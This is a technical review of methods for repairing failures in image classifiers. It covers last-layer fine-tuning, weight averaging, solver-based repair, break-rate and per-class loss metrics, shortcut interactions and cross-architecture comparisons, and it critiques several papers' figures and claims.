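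An analysis by Lee and colleagues also suggests that changing the last layer causes forgetting. They consider the two-layer network without φ, fine-tuned on a few examples that contain some new input directions. Training *B* changes its response only along directions present in those examples, whereas training *v* changes how the network uses all of *B*, including directions absent from the examples. They prove that in some such cases training only *B* reaches zero error on the new distribution, while training both layers never does. The proof concerns an idealised network, but the point about *v* also applies to last-layer repairs.

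In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues found that full fine-tuning can do worse on pictures unlike the fine-tuning data than training only the last layer, when the original features are good and the shift is large. Training all the layers had distorted features still needed to classify those pictures. This conflicts less with Lee and colleagues' result than it seems to, because Lee and colleagues tested on the same distribution they trained on, while Kumar and colleagues tested on a different one, which is closer to the question of spillover. As a compromise, Kumar and colleagues proposed training the last layer first and then the whole network.

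More recent work on vision transformers found that the final layers don't always provide the best features. *Layer by layer, module by module* (2026) froze a transformer and trained a new linear classifier on the features of each layer. The further the test pictures were from the original training data, the worse the final layers did compared with intermediate ones. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) covers flowers, ordinary small photographs, pictures with altered contrast and pictures with speckle noise. The final layer did well on the first two, while intermediate layers became more useful on the other two. After the researchers fine-tuned the transformer, accuracy again rose steadily towards the final layers.

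On altered photographs, the features that reach a transformer's last layer may have already lost information useful for the repair. A developer could check this with little compute before the repair by training linear classifiers on the features from several layers. If the best classifier uses an intermediate layer, retraining only the last layer is unlikely to be the best repair.

Another option for transformers is to train just the normalisation layers, which rescale the features between the other layers. In a Base-size vision transformer, these hold about 38,000 of the 86 million weights. *Exploiting Layer Normalization Fine-tuning in Visual Transformer Foundation Models for Classification* (2025) reports that success depends on how well the fine-tuning pictures represent the full range of new pictures. For a failure region, this means sampling many combinations of darkness and rotation,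 because photographs altered by only the top-ranked combination would represent a small part of the region.

Developers can automate the choice of layers. One way is to fine-tune each block separately and keep the best, which takes one run per block. Lee and colleagues also tried a rule that needs only a single run. It sets the learning rate for each group of weights in proportion to the size of the group's gradient divided by the size of its weights. On the ten-class corrupted pictures, this rule reached 81.4%, between full fine-tuning and the best block.

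The choice of optimiser can matter as much as the choice of layers. Lee and colleagues tested a vision transformer on tissue images from different hospitals. With stochastic gradient descent, fine-tuning the first layer gave 95.6% accuracy and fine-tuning the last gave 90.1%. When they used AdamW, which adapts the step size to each weight, for both the original training and the fine-tuning, accuracy was 96.2% before fine-tuning, 96.9% after fine-tuning the first layer and 96.7% after fine-tuning the last. A comparison of layers under one optimiser may therefore not hold under another.

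### Mixing in ordinary pictures

Whichever layers the developer trains, the repair photographs alone don't train the network to keep classifying the starfish correctly. The simplest protection is to add ordinary pictures to the fine-tuning set. In the invented example, if the fine-tuning set includes the starfish *x′*, its error grows as its margin shrinks, and training on that error pushes the weights back.

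This protection has a price that one can calculate. The goldfish-minus-starfish margin depends on the difference between two rows of *W*. Moving the margin of the goldfish by 1.6 while leaving the starfish exactly where it was requires a change in that difference that is perpendicular to *h′*. For a similarity *s*, the smallest such change is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-s^2}}$$

times as large as without the protection. At a similarity of 0.9 this is 2.3 times as large, and at 0.2 only 1.02 times. Protecting a very similar picture thus takes a larger weight change, which can disturb other pictures that nobody put into the set.

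*Patching open-vocabulary models by interpolating weights* (Ilharco, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) compares mixing with the paper's own method, which averages the old and new weights. The experiments used CLIP, which represents pictures and captions in a shared space and can therefore classify pictures into any classes that a user describes in words. Continuing CLIP's original training alongside the fine-tuning was difficult because CLIP had learned from batches of about 32,000 pictures. With smaller batches, ImageNet accuracy fell even when the repair data had zero weight. Averaging did as well as mixing or better on CLIP, but mixing did better on a network that the researchers had trained from the start with batches of 512.

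The batch problem arises because CLIP's training compares each picture with all the captions in its batch. An ordinary ImageNet classifier learns from each picture's label separately, and its training data are available, so mixing in the original data should be easier for the networks that Sagar and colleagues repaired. A developer whose original data are private or lost needs another method.

### Averaging old and new weights

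Ilharco and colleagues first fine-tune the network on the weak task, then take a weighted average of the two sets of weights:

$$\theta_{\text{patch}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{new}}$$

They picked α, between 0 and 1, by testing the averages on held-out pictures from both the weak task and a task the network already did well. Trying a new α requires no further training. Across nine tasks on which a large CLIP transformer was weak, such as reading house numbers and classifying satellite images, accuracy rose by 15 to 60 percentage points, while ImageNet accuracy fell by less than one point. Unlike Sagar and colleagues, they froze the last layer and trained the rest.

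Averaging helps much less when the repair changes only the last layer. The logits are linear in that layer's weights, so averaging multiplies every change in the logits by α. In the invented example, the dark goldfish is classified correctly only if α is at least 0.87. The starfish with a similarity of 0.9 stays correct only if α is below 0.69, so no value works for both. If its similarity were 0.65, any α between 0.87 and 0.96 would work. When the earlier layers have changed too, the logits no longer change linearly with α, and an average can keep most of the repair with little loss of accuracy elsewhere.

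Even then, much of the benefit of averaging is convenience. Ilharco and colleagues found that stopping the fine-tuning early, penalising distance from the old weights or lowering the learning rate gave about the same trade-offs between new and old accuracy, but each required fresh training runs. A method that protects the weights most important to earlier tasks did slightly better than averaging on two of three tasks and worse on the third, and it needs the original training data.

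Averaging seems most useful when repairs are made one after another, as in Sagar and colleagues' cycle. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned a small CLIP transformer on nine tasks in turn. Its combined accuracy on the new tasks and ImageNet ended 11 points above the original network's when they averaged after each task, and 4.6 points below it when they didn't. The method worked better on larger networks, and less well on ResNets than on transformers of similar size. *Understanding Overadaptation in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, by Hao, Pan and colleagues, reports that combining the original model with its fine-tuned version also reduces forgetting in language models.

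None of these tasks closely matches a repair for dark photographs. House numbers and satellite images look very different from most ImageNet photographs, whereas a dark photograph of a goldfish shares its class and many of its features with a bright one. This overlap could make the trade-off harder, or the repair could also improve classification of the bright photographs.

### Repair with a guarantee

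Fine-tuning lowers the average error and promises nothing about any particular picture. A solver, a program that looks for numbers satisfying a list of conditions, can do that. For a last-layer repair the conditions are simple. Picture *i*, with true class *y*, is right by a margin of at least γ if

$$(w_y-w_k)\cdot h_i + b_y-b_k \geq \gamma \quad\text{for every other class } k$$

where *w<sub>k</sub>* is the row of *W* for class *k*. All of these conditions are linear in the weights, so a solver can find the smallest weight change that satisfies them or establish that none exists. The developer can list pictures to correct and pictures to keep as they are.

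Earlier layers are harder because the logits do not depend on their weights linearly. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *WARP*, repair the layer just before the last one in transformers that classify text. Their method replaces the true effect of a weight change with a straight-line approximation and solves

$$\min_{\beta,\,\xi}\ \frac{\rho}{2}\|\beta\|^2+\lambda\sum_i \xi_i$$

subject to

$$g_i+a_i\cdot\beta+\xi_i\geq\gamma_s \quad\text{(inputs to repair)}$$

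$$g_j+a_j\cdot\beta\geq\gamma_h \quad\text{(inputs to preserve)}$$

Here β describes the weight change, *g* is an input's current margin and *a* is the approximate effect of β on that margin. The nonnegative number ξ<sub>i</sub> measures how far input *i* still falls short of its required margin, and ρ and λ set how much the solver penalises large weight changes and shortfalls. After each solution, the program updates the weights, computes a new approximation and solves again until every repaired input reaches its required margin.

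In their tests, the method corrected all the inputs on the repair list and preserved all those on the other list. Fine-tuning the full layer also corrected the whole repair list, but of all the methods compared, it generalised worst to attacks outside that list. On these unseen attacks, the solver did up to 18.8 percentage points better than the gradient-based methods. The attacks were deliberately altered texts, sorted into far fewer classes than ImageNet has, so the size of the advantage may not carry over to dark photographs.

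The guarantee also covers only the listed inputs, and only if the repeated solving succeeds. Hsu and colleagues add a certified radius around each repaired input, within which small changes cannot flip the answer. But this radius applies to the features that enter the repaired layer, so a user cannot tell from it how much a photograph can darken before the answer might change. If the layer has too little influence on the margins, the method first fine-tunes it together with the last layer. The researchers drew up their lists after this step, so a prediction broken by the preliminary fine-tuning would not count against the repair.

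One of their objections to last-layer repair is weaker for image classifiers. A text classifier with two classes has only two rows of last-layer weights, which soon limits what a solver can do. ResNet50 has 1,000 rows of 2,048 weights. As long as no picture's features are a weighted sum of the others', these weights can be set to give up to 2,048 pictures any labels at once. For the small EfficientNetV2, which has 1,280 features, this is guaranteed only for up to 1,280 pictures. A solver can therefore fit wrong labels perfectly too, so success on the list is no evidence that the repaired model will classify new dark photographs correctly.

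## Measuring what the repair changed across the input space

To measure what a repair changed beyond the photographs used to make it, a developer can run the old and new networks on the same unseen photographs and count how many are classified correctly by both networks, only the old one, only the new one, or neither.

| | New network right | New network wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old network right | kept (*K*) | broken (*B*) |
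| Old network wrong | repaired (*R*) | still wrong (*S*) |

Three rates follow from these counts:

$$\text{repair rate}=\frac{R}{R+S}\qquad \text{break rate}=\frac{B}{K+B}\qquad \text{negative flip rate}=\frac{B}{K+B+R+S}$$

The repair rate normally covers only the errors that the repair targeted, such as those on dark, rotated photographs. The break rate is a share of the photographs that the old network got right, while the negative flip rate is a share of all photographs. These two rates are almost equal for a very accurate network. But for AlexNet, which is right on 56.5% of ImageNet, a break rate of 10% is a negative flip rate of only 5.65%, so the choice of rate can affect a comparison between networks.

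A repair with a high repair rate and a low break rate can still increase the total number of errors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the failure region holds 2% of all inputs. The repair lowers the failure probability there from 60% to 20% but raises it on all other inputs from 5% to 6%. Out of 100,000 photographs, 2,000 are in the region, and errors on them fall from 1,200 to 400. Errors on the other 98,000 rise from 4,900 to 5,880. The repair removes 800 errors and adds 980, which raises the total failure probability from 6.10% to 6.28%. If the repair broke no photographs inside the region and fixed none outside it, the repair rate in the region is 67% and the break rate outside it is about 1%.

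The same repair would be a gain if the region held more than about 2.4% of inputs. It could be worth having at 2% if errors on dark photographs are more harmful than others, but the developer should then state that weighting.

A rise in the error rate from 5% to 6% is easy to miss when each network is tested on a separate sample of 1,000 photographs, because the standard error of the difference is about one percentage point, as large as the rise itself. If both networks label the same 1,000 photographs and all the changes are for the worse, the standard error is about 0.3 points, because photographs on which the networks agree no longer add noise. Using the same photographs also reveals changes that cancel out in the total. For example, errors would also rise from 4,900 to 5,880 if the new network mislabeled 3,000 photographs that the old one had labeled correctly and corrected 2,020 others.

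Some repair methods include such a check. In *DeepProv*, Ben Hmida, Amich and colleagues (2025) test each candidate repair's effect on the target and whether the network keeps its core function. They say that an earlier method, which fine-tunes single layers, often lowers performance on unseen inputs, though that method competes with their own.

### Classes that lose while the average holds

Even a break rate is an average, and the losses can be concentrated in a few classes. The best measurements of this concentration come from repairing backdoors. A backdoor is a weakness that an attacker plants in a network so that it labels ordinary pictures normally but gives the attacker's chosen answer when a picture contains a trigger, such as a small pattern. Pictures with the trigger are in effect a failure region that the attacker created deliberately.

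Song, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*, compared six repair methods on three collections of small pictures. Each method could use 5% of the training pictures, without triggers. From the versions that each method produced, the researchers kept the one with the highest overall accuracy among those where the attack worked at most 10% of the time. A developer who looked only at averages would have made the same choice. They then computed the loss for each class *c*,

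$$D_c=\max\big(0,\;A_c^{\text{old}}-A_c^{\text{new}}\big)$$

where *A<sub>c</sub>* is the accuracy on ordinary pictures of that class. These are some of their results on CIFAR-100, a collection with 100 classes, in percentage points.

| Repair method and attack | Change in overall accuracy | Mean loss in the worst-hit fifth of classes | Loss in the worst-hit class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, fixed pattern | −0.58 | 7.05 | 13.67 |
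| Fine-tuning, slight warping | +1.98 | 3.27 | 9.00 |
| Pruning of sensitive neurons, fixed pattern | −1.91 | 12.43 | 52.00 |
| Moving the weights away from the old ones, trigger that varies by picture | +0.72 | 11.13 | 25.00 |

In the last row, overall accuracy improved and the attack almost never worked any more, but one class lost 24 to 26 points of accuracy in each of three runs. Gains in other classes outweighed this loss. Even without such gains, a 52-point loss in one of 100 equally common classes would lower overall accuracy by only 0.52 points, or about 0.05 points with ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

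The smaller losses in the last column may be due to chance, because CIFAR-100 has only 100 test pictures per class and the column shows the worst of 100 classes. Suppose a repair changed the result on 10% of pictures at random, as often for the better as for the worse. The net change in a class would typically be about 3 points, and the worst of 100 classes would lose about 8. Fine-tuning's loss of 9 points is close to what chance could produce, but the losses of 25 and 52 points are much larger.

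Different repair methods tend to harm different classes, so the developer cannot simply monitor a list of vulnerable ones. When Song and colleagues compared the worst-hit classes of two repair methods on the same network, the median overlap was 0.22, on a scale where 1 means identical sets. In 36 of 48 combinations of data, attack and method, the attacker's target class was never the worst hit. The general pattern of a steady average with losses in some classes also appeared on two other convolutional architectures.

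Backdoor repairs change more of the network than a last-layer repair does, so the losses from a last-layer repair may differ in size from these. They would probably occur in classes whose features resemble those of the repair photographs. Sagar and colleagues average their failure scores over photographs of all classes, so their plots would not show such losses.

### The distance between failure surfaces

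To assess how a repair at one alteration affects the rest of the concept space, Sagar and colleagues used the Wasserstein distance. Imagine two heaps of sand of equal weight on the same floor. The distance between them is the least work that turns the first into the second, where work is the amount of sand times how far it has to go:

$$W=\min_{\pi}\sum_{i,j}\pi_{ij}\,d(i,j)$$

Here π<sub>ij</sub> is the amount moved from point *i* to point *j*, and *d(i, j)* is the distance between the points. The failure scores take the place of the sand. If a repair moves a score of 0.2 from the strongest of five darkness levels to the next one down, the distance between the scores before and after is 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. Moving it to the weakest level gives 0.2 × 4 = 0.8.

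The distance measures how far the scores have moved but has no sign, so it doesn't show whether the network now fails less often. Making a repair, undoing it, and doing damage of equal size all give the same distance.

Sagar and colleagues report two values for each network at each radius around the repaired point, which is alteration (4, 0, 1) in their example. If the three numbers follow the order in which the paper lists the changes, this is a 20-degree rotation with no darkening and a slight change in saturation.

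| Radius | AlexNet | ResNet50 | EfficientNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.08 and 7.92 | 7.02 and 13.99 | 3.40 and 8.49 |
| 2 | 5.37 and 1.31 | 9.91 and 2.69 | 0.015 and 0.029 |
| 4 | 0.17 and 0.61 | 2.09 and 1.57 | 0.12 and 0.16 |
| 5 | 0.07 and 0.01 | 0.42 and 0.32 | 0.14 and 0.14 |

(At radius 3 the values are 5.54 and 1.95 for AlexNet, and 1.70 and 2.82 for ResNet50.)

The paper's text and caption describe these numbers differently. According to the text, they are distances between the failure surfaces before and after the repair. That would give one number per network and radius, which leaves the second number unexplained. If either number is this distance, the scores changed much more near the repaired point than five steps away. Sagar and colleagues draw this conclusion, and add that the effect is even more concentrated in EfficientNetV2, whose values drop almost to zero at radius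 2.

This would be only mild evidence that the repair was local. A softmax turns low Q-values into very small scores, so the scores far from the peak may have changed little even if the network's failures there changed a lot.

According to the caption, the first value describes the surface of the original network and the second that of the fine-tuned one, each measured around that network's own point of maximum probability. The higher second values at radius 1 would mean that the surface became more uneven right beside the peak in all three networks, but they would not show how much the repair changed each network elsewhere. If the peak moved, the two values describe different parts of the concept space.

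The numbers are also oddly large. Two points that are each one step from the repaired point are at most two steps apart, so for scores that add up to one, the distance at radius 1 could be at most 2, or 4 if squared. ResNet50's value is 13.99. Sagar and colleagues must have used some other unit or scaling, which they do not state, so the values are hard to compare with anything outside the table.

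Running the exhaustive test of all 125 alterations once before and once after the repair would avoid these difficulties, because it would directly measure the repair rate and break rate at every point in the cube. Both runs would take about nine hours in total for all three networks.

### New peaks and larger changes

Sagar and colleagues say that the new, lower peaks on the repaired EfficientNetV2 may be on alterations that seldom occur in practice, and that a user who is still dissatisfied can repair those too. They also report that the agent found fewer failures in all three classifiers after fine-tuning. This count is better evidence of improvement than the peaks are, though it depends on which alterations the agent tried.

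Whether the new peaks are unlikely in practice depends on the application, and a developer can put a number on it. If a share *p(a)* of the inputs has alteration *a*, the total failure probability changes by

$$\Delta F=\sum_a p(a)\,\big[f_{\text{new}}(a)-f_{\text{old}}(a)\big]$$

where *f(a)* is the failure probability under that alteration. Suppose the repaired alteration makes up 1% of inputs and its failure probability falls by 40 points, while another makes up 5% and its failure probability rises by 10. The total then rises by 0.1 points, although the second alteration may still have the lower peak. Sagar and colleagues give no such shares for rotation, darkness and saturation, so their remark that the new peaks may be rare remains a guess.

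They also looked at a different kind of repair, adversarial training. The fast gradient sign method changes every pixel by a tiny amount ε in whichever direction increases the network's error:

$$x'=x+\epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L)$$

Training on such pictures makes a network less sensitive to changes that a person would barely notice. In their test, the trained network became more robust near the unaltered photograph, at (0, 0, 0), but still failed at more distant points such as (3, 4, 4). They conclude that developers should map a network's failures before trying to change its decision boundaries.

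The result is believable but less informative than it sounds, because tiny pixel changes and strong darkening differ in kind as well as in size. The failure at (3, 4, 4) could mean that the protection does not extend to changes that large, or that it never covered darkening and rotation at all. Testing larger pixel changes of the same type would distinguish between the two explanations.

### Whether repeated repairs converge

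Fine-tuning again at each new peak works only if later repairs leave the earlier ones intact and the total number of failures keeps falling. But when Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned their small network on nine tasks in a row without averaging, it ended up worse than it began. The remaining evidence comes from networks that were trained on one kind of difficulty and then tested on another.

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, trained copies of a ResNet-50 from scratch on distorted pictures in 16 broad classes, such as dog and chair. The networks consistently did better than people on the distortion they had trained on, but did extremely poorly on others. Salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white, while uniform noise shifts each pixel by a random amount. The two look much alike to people, but a network trained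 on salt-and-pepper noise performed at chance on uniform noise.

A repair for one kind of noise may therefore do nothing for another, and a developer might need a separate repair for each kind of distortion. These networks are an extreme case because they saw only one distortion during training, whereas a fine-tuned network starts with features learned from ordinary photographs. A sequence of repairs can still converge when a repair doesn't help elsewhere, and is at risk of not converging only if each repair causes new harm.

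Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, found such harm. They studied shortcuts, cues that predict the label in the training data but are not part of the object being classified. Each of their UrbanCars images shows an urban or country car against an urban or country background, with a second object beside it, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. In the training images, the background matches the car type 95% of the time, and so does the second object. A ResNet-50 with ordinary training learned to rely on both.

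The table gives accuracies in per cent, calculated from the reported overall accuracies and gaps. The "ordinary mix" has the same proportions as the training pictures.

| Training | Ordinary mix | Unusual background | Unusual object | Both unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.6 | 82.3 | 86.4 | 28.4 |
| Whole network, data resampled with object labels | 93.1 | 32.9 | 95.6 | 30.7 |
| Last layer only, object labels | 97.4 | 78.3 | 88.8 | 32.5 |
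| Last layer only, background labels | 97.4 | 87.6 | 83.8 | 38.5 |
| Last layer only, both kinds of label | 89.7 | 79.0 | 82.8 | 44.5 |

Removing the reliance on the object made the network depend far more on the background. Accuracy on unusual backgrounds fell from 82.3% to 32.9% when the whole network was free to change, but by only 4 points when just the last layer was retrained.

Li and colleagues count the last row as a success on both shortcuts because they measure the gap in accuracy between each group and the ordinary mix. Both gaps shrank, but this was because accuracy on the ordinary mix fell by 8 points. This network is less accurate than the original on pictures with one unusual element, and more accurate only on those where both elements are unusual.

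They also retrained the last layer of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the setting closest to Sagar and colleagues' repair. Many training pictures of cartons have a Chinese watermark, and adding a similar watermark to all the test pictures lowered accuracy by 25.4 points. Retraining on watermarked pictures of all classes reduced that drop to 5.8 points. Reliance on texture did not increase, and the accuracy drop from changed backgrounds rose only slightly, from 5.19 to 5.34 points.

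Retraining against texture raised the watermark's effect on the carton class from 30 to 36 points, but the ImageNet test set has only 50 pictures of cartons, so the increase amounts to three pictures. This kind of harm is clear on UrbanCars, where the researchers planted two strong shortcuts, but weak for last-layer repairs on ImageNet.

Their own remedy is to train a separate last layer for each kind of change, plus a classifier that estimates which kind a picture shows. The network uses that estimate to combine the layers' answers. On UrbanCars, this gave 94.6%, 94.0% and 90.8% accuracy on the three difficult groups, and 96.7% on the ordinary mix. The method requires knowing the kinds of shortcut in advance. A developer repairing failures on dark photographs could try the same design, keeping the old last layer for bright ones.

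Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, offers an explanation of why one repair can hurt some pictures and still be a step forward. In his simplified model, each cue has a strength *s*, and the network is right when the margin

$$M=s_{\text{object}}+\sum_{\text{agreeing}}s_j-\sum_{\text{conflicting}}s_j$$

is positive. The sums run over the shortcuts that nobody has repaired yet. Take a network that recognises birds, with strengths of 2 for the bird, 3 for the background and 2 for a watermark. A bird on an unusual background with the usual watermark has a margin of 2 + 2 − 3 = 1, so the network is right. Repairing the watermark removes its contribution. The margin becomes 2 − 3 = −1, and the network is now wrong, because the watermark had been compensating for the background.

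For a bird with both an unusual background and an unusual watermark, the same repair raises the margin from −3 to −1. Once the background is repaired too, every picture has a margin of 2. In this model, a further repair can make the network misclassify some groups of pictures, but it never lowers the worst group's margin. The network classifies every group correctly once the object outweighs the remaining shortcuts combined. Repeated repairs therefore converge, provided each one removes its shortcut completely and permanently.

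Alavi's tests on a ResNet-50 fit this pattern. The network classified photographs of birds that he had pasted onto land or water backgrounds, and some of the images had a watermark.

| Shortcuts repaired | Accuracy with only the background unusual | Accuracy with only the watermark unusual | Accuracy in the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9% | 97.3% | 66.5% |
| Background | | 93.5% | 93.4% |
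| Watermark | 86.2% | | 85.8% |
| Both | | | 98.2% |

With both shortcuts repaired, retraining only the last layer still brought accuracy on the worst group to 95.7%. On a smaller network trained from scratch to tell cats from dogs, last-layer retraining reached only 19.0% because the network's features barely represented the animals. Retraining the whole network reached 71.3%.

Two other results are less encouraging for developers who want to stop early or automate the repair. When the cat and dog pictures contained eight shortcuts and Alavi repaired four, accuracy fell by 42.4 points on pictures where only the other four conflicted with the label. When 5% of the bird pictures used to repair the background had the wrong label, accuracy in the worst group dropped from 93.4% to 63.4%. Similar labeling errors could arise if the photographs used for a repair are too dark for anyone to identify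 the object.

The theory is new, and Alavi discloses that AI tools helped draft the proofs and an AI model checked them, though his simulations closely match the theory. A more important limitation here is that darkness is not a shortcut. It makes the object harder to see without favouring any class, so repairing it doesn't remove support from other pictures. A last-layer repair for dark photographs can still do damage through similar features, and no theorem guarantees that this damage shrinks each round.

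*MiMu* (2025) proposes a way to reduce several shortcuts in transformers at once but leaves the effects of their interaction to future research. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, points out that most evaluations check only whether a network avoids the known shortcuts, so they would miss a network that switched to an unknown one.

It is also difficult to tell when to stop. With eight shortcuts present, changing one at a time rarely changed the network's answer, because the other seven still supported it. In three of five runs, a test for changed answers found nothing to repair. A test that measured changes in the logits found all eight. Sagar and colleagues' agent receives the same reward of −1 for every correct answer, however narrow the margin. It changes rotation, darkness and saturation together, which helps, but a weakness that appears only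 in combination with a fourth condition would not affect its scores.

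## Repeating the repair on other architectures

Procedure transfer should be the easiest of the three kinds of transfer, because only the recipe moves to the new network. When Sagar and colleagues ran their last-layer recipe on all three classifiers, the number of failures the agent found fell least in EfficientNetV2.

### One recipe on three classifiers

Sagar and colleagues attribute this order to accuracy. The agent finds fewer failures in a more accurate network, so a repair has fewer to remove. This explanation is reasonable, but it makes the drop in the count a poor measure of how well the repair worked. The agent found 499 failures in AlexNet, 153 in ResNet50 and 109 in EfficientNetV2. Removing a fifth of each network's failures would lower the counts by about 100, 31 and 22. The drop would be smallest in EfficientNetV2 even though the repair had worked equally well in all three.

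After fine-tuning, the agent's reward fell on ResNet50 and EfficientNetV2 but rose on AlexNet. Sagar and colleagues suggest that AlexNet fails under so many alterations that repairing the failures under one of them does not improve the network overall. This could explain why the reward did not fall, but not why the reward rose while the number of failures went down.

The total reward can rise even as failures fall, because a wrong label earns more when the classifier is more confident. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AlexNet mislabels 500 of 1,000 altered photographs before the repair, always at 60% confidence, and 400 after it, always at 90%. With a scaling constant of 1, the total reward rises from −297 to +279, although there are 100 fewer failures. Fine-tuning may have made AlexNet's remaining mistakes more confident, or the two agents may have learned different behaviors. Comparing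 the average confidence of the wrong answers before and after the repair would help to distinguish these explanations.

Even if the repair really did least for EfficientNetV2, three networks are too few to find out why.

| | AlexNet | ResNet50 | EfficientNetV2, large version |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy | 56.5% | 80.9% | 85.8% |
| Weights in the whole network | 61.1 million | 25.6 million | 118.5 million |
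| Share of weights in the last layer | 6.7% | 8.0% | 1.1% |

Sagar and colleagues describe the three architectures as increasing in both complexity and accuracy. Accuracy does increase in that order, but the number of weights does not, because ResNet50 has the fewest. EfficientNetV2 is the most accurate, largest and newest of the three, and last-layer fine-tuning trains the smallest share of its weights. Any of these differences, or its training recipe, could explain the small change.

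The shared settings also did not make the recipe uniform across networks. In one step of last-layer training, the margin of the training picture changes in proportion to *h · h*, the squared length of its feature vector. If one network's feature vectors are twice as long as another's, the same learning rate moves its margins four times as far at the same level of error. It would be fairer to fine-tune each network until the failure probability in its own region had fallen by the same proportion, and then compare the break rates elsewhere.

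Separating the causes requires comparing networks that differ in one respect at a time. ResNets with 50, 101 and 152 layers share a design but differ in size. Checkpoints of one ResNet50 from different points in training have the same size and design but different accuracies. Several copies trained from different random starting weights would show how much the result varies when nothing else changes.

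### Sixteen methods on five networks

You et al. ran a much larger comparison, with 16 repair methods and five networks. Six of the methods retrain or fine-tune the whole network, two change selected layers and eight change selected neurons or weights. They used the settings that each method's developers recommended, ran everything three times, and used separate images for repair, selecting the best version and testing. The methods target misclassifications in general, so the results help show whether a method works on another network but provide little evidence about failure regions.

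Half of the methods worked on all five networks. The last column below shows how many methods ran without lowering accuracy by more than 10%.

| Network | Pictures | Classes | Layers | Accuracy before repair | Usable methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet5 | MNIST (handwritten digits) | 10 | 8 | 97.9% | 14 of 16 |
| FaceNet | UTKFace (faces) | 2 | 11 | 90.3% | 12 of 16 |
| VGG16 | CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 10 | 42 | 86.2% | 15 of 16 |
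| ResNet18 | CIFAR-10S (the same, some without colour) | 10 | 69 | 65.5% | 13 of 16 |
| DenseNet121 | ImageNet | 1,000 | 249 | 71.7% | 9 of 16 |

That leaves 17 of the 80 combinations. In ten, the method did not fit the network or the data. REASSURE, for example, needs at least three fully connected layers in a row, and VERE can only repair fully connected layers with as many outputs as inputs. NeuRecover compares the network with earlier versions of itself, which were unavailable for the ready-made DenseNet121. In two combinations, the method failed while running; 3M-DNN, for instance, ran out of memory on DenseNet121. In the remaining five, the method ran but ruined the network. Editable Training, which retrains a network so that later corrections are easy to make, accounted for three of these.

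Apricot's results vary widely between architectures. The method trains about 20 more copies of the network, each on part of the training data, then moves the original network's weights towards those of the copies that label a picture correctly and away from those of the copies that do not. It repaired over 70% of the errors on LeNet5 but 2.62% on ResNet18, and it lowered accuracy by more than 10% on DenseNet121. Arachne, which changes a few selected weights, repaired 12.7% of the errors on LeNet5, 5.4% on VGG16, 4.3% on ResNet18 and 0.34% (about 24 of some 7,000) on DenseNet121.

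The formula printed with these percentages needs a correction. It divides the number of repaired pictures by the number of all test pictures, but the published values fit a share of the errors, which is the usual meaning of a repair rate. LeNet5 gets only 105 of the 5,000 MNIST test pictures wrong, so even a perfect repair would score 2.1% under the printed formula. Apricot broke 0.39% of the test pictures, or about 20, and raised accuracy by 1.18% in relative terms, a net gain of about 58 pictures. It must therefore have repaired about 77 pictures, which is 74% of the errors but only 1.5% of all test pictures.

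By the same arithmetic, Apricot did more harm than good on ResNet18, repairing about 90 of 3,446 errors and breaking about 133 correct predictions. A method repaired more than 5% of the errors without lowering accuracy in only 11 of the 63 usable combinations, and 10 of those 11 used a method that retrains or fine-tunes the whole network.

You et al. conclude that current methods work better on small networks and lose their effect as networks become more complex. Their results clearly show this pattern, but the cause is unclear because each network used a different set of pictures. DenseNet121 was the deepest network and the only one with 1,000 classes. Its repair set had 25,000 pictures, or 25 per class, whereas LeNet5's had 500 per class. DenseNet121 was also the only pretrained network, while the researchers trained the other four from scratch.

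"Complex" is ambiguous here too, because DenseNet121 has the most layers but, at about 8 million, fewer weights than VGG16. Running all five architectures on CIFAR-10 with the same repair images would show how much of the decline is due to the architecture.

Settings are another possible cause. Using each method's recommended settings makes the comparison fair, but those settings came from the networks their inventors used, which were mostly small. When Apricot ruins DenseNet121, the method may not suit the network, or its settings may have moved the weights too far.

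Three methods that fine-tune or retrain on selected or altered pictures (FSGMix, DeepRepair and HUDD) worked on every network, a more encouraging result for a recipe like that of Sagar and colleagues. On ImageNet they repaired a larger share of the errors than search methods such as Arachne did, without lowering accuracy. But they became much slower, with FSGMix taking 9 minutes on LeNet5 and more than 25 hours on DenseNet121.

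### A method from convolutional networks on a vision transformer

None of the five networks was a transformer, but Ishimoto and colleagues tested Arachne on a vision transformer. They fine-tuned it on CIFAR-100, where it reached 91.18% accuracy, and on Tiny-ImageNet, a 200-class collection, where it reached 86.34%. Averaged over 18 repair tasks, each for one kind of mistake, the repair rate was 17.1% for Arachne and 74.7% for their own method, RepTran.

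Both methods work on the feed-forward part of a transformer block, two fully connected layers with a nonlinear function between them. Ishimoto and colleagues applied them to the last of the network's 12 blocks. The methods go through the same stages:

1. They rate each weight by its influence on the output and by how strongly the error on the targeted pictures depends on it.
2. They select a set of suspicious weights. Arachne takes every weight that no other weight beats on both ratings, which comes to about 11. RepTran multiplies the ratings by a score for the neuron that the weight belongs to, then takes the top 472.
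3. They search for new values with differential evolution. This keeps a population of candidate repairs, mixes them at random, and retains those that correct more targeted pictures and break fewer others.

RepTran's neuron score is high if the neuron is very active on the targeted errors and its activity varies differently on errors than on correct predictions. This score is what adapts the method to transformers, but it explains less of RepTran's lead than the number of weights does. Ishimoto and colleagues also tested a version of Arachne that takes a fixed number of weights, those with the highest average of the two ratings. They combined the repair rate *r* and the share *k* of correct predictions that survive into one score, the harmonic mean:

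$$H=\frac{2rk}{r+k}$$

| Weights changed | RepTran, CIFAR-100 | Arachne version, CIFAR-100 | RepTran, Tiny-ImageNet | Arachne version, Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.494 | 0.263 | 0.430 | 0.313 |
| 236 | 0.910 | 0.853 | 0.810 | 0.789 |
| 472 | 0.914 | 0.908 | 0.814 | 0.811 |
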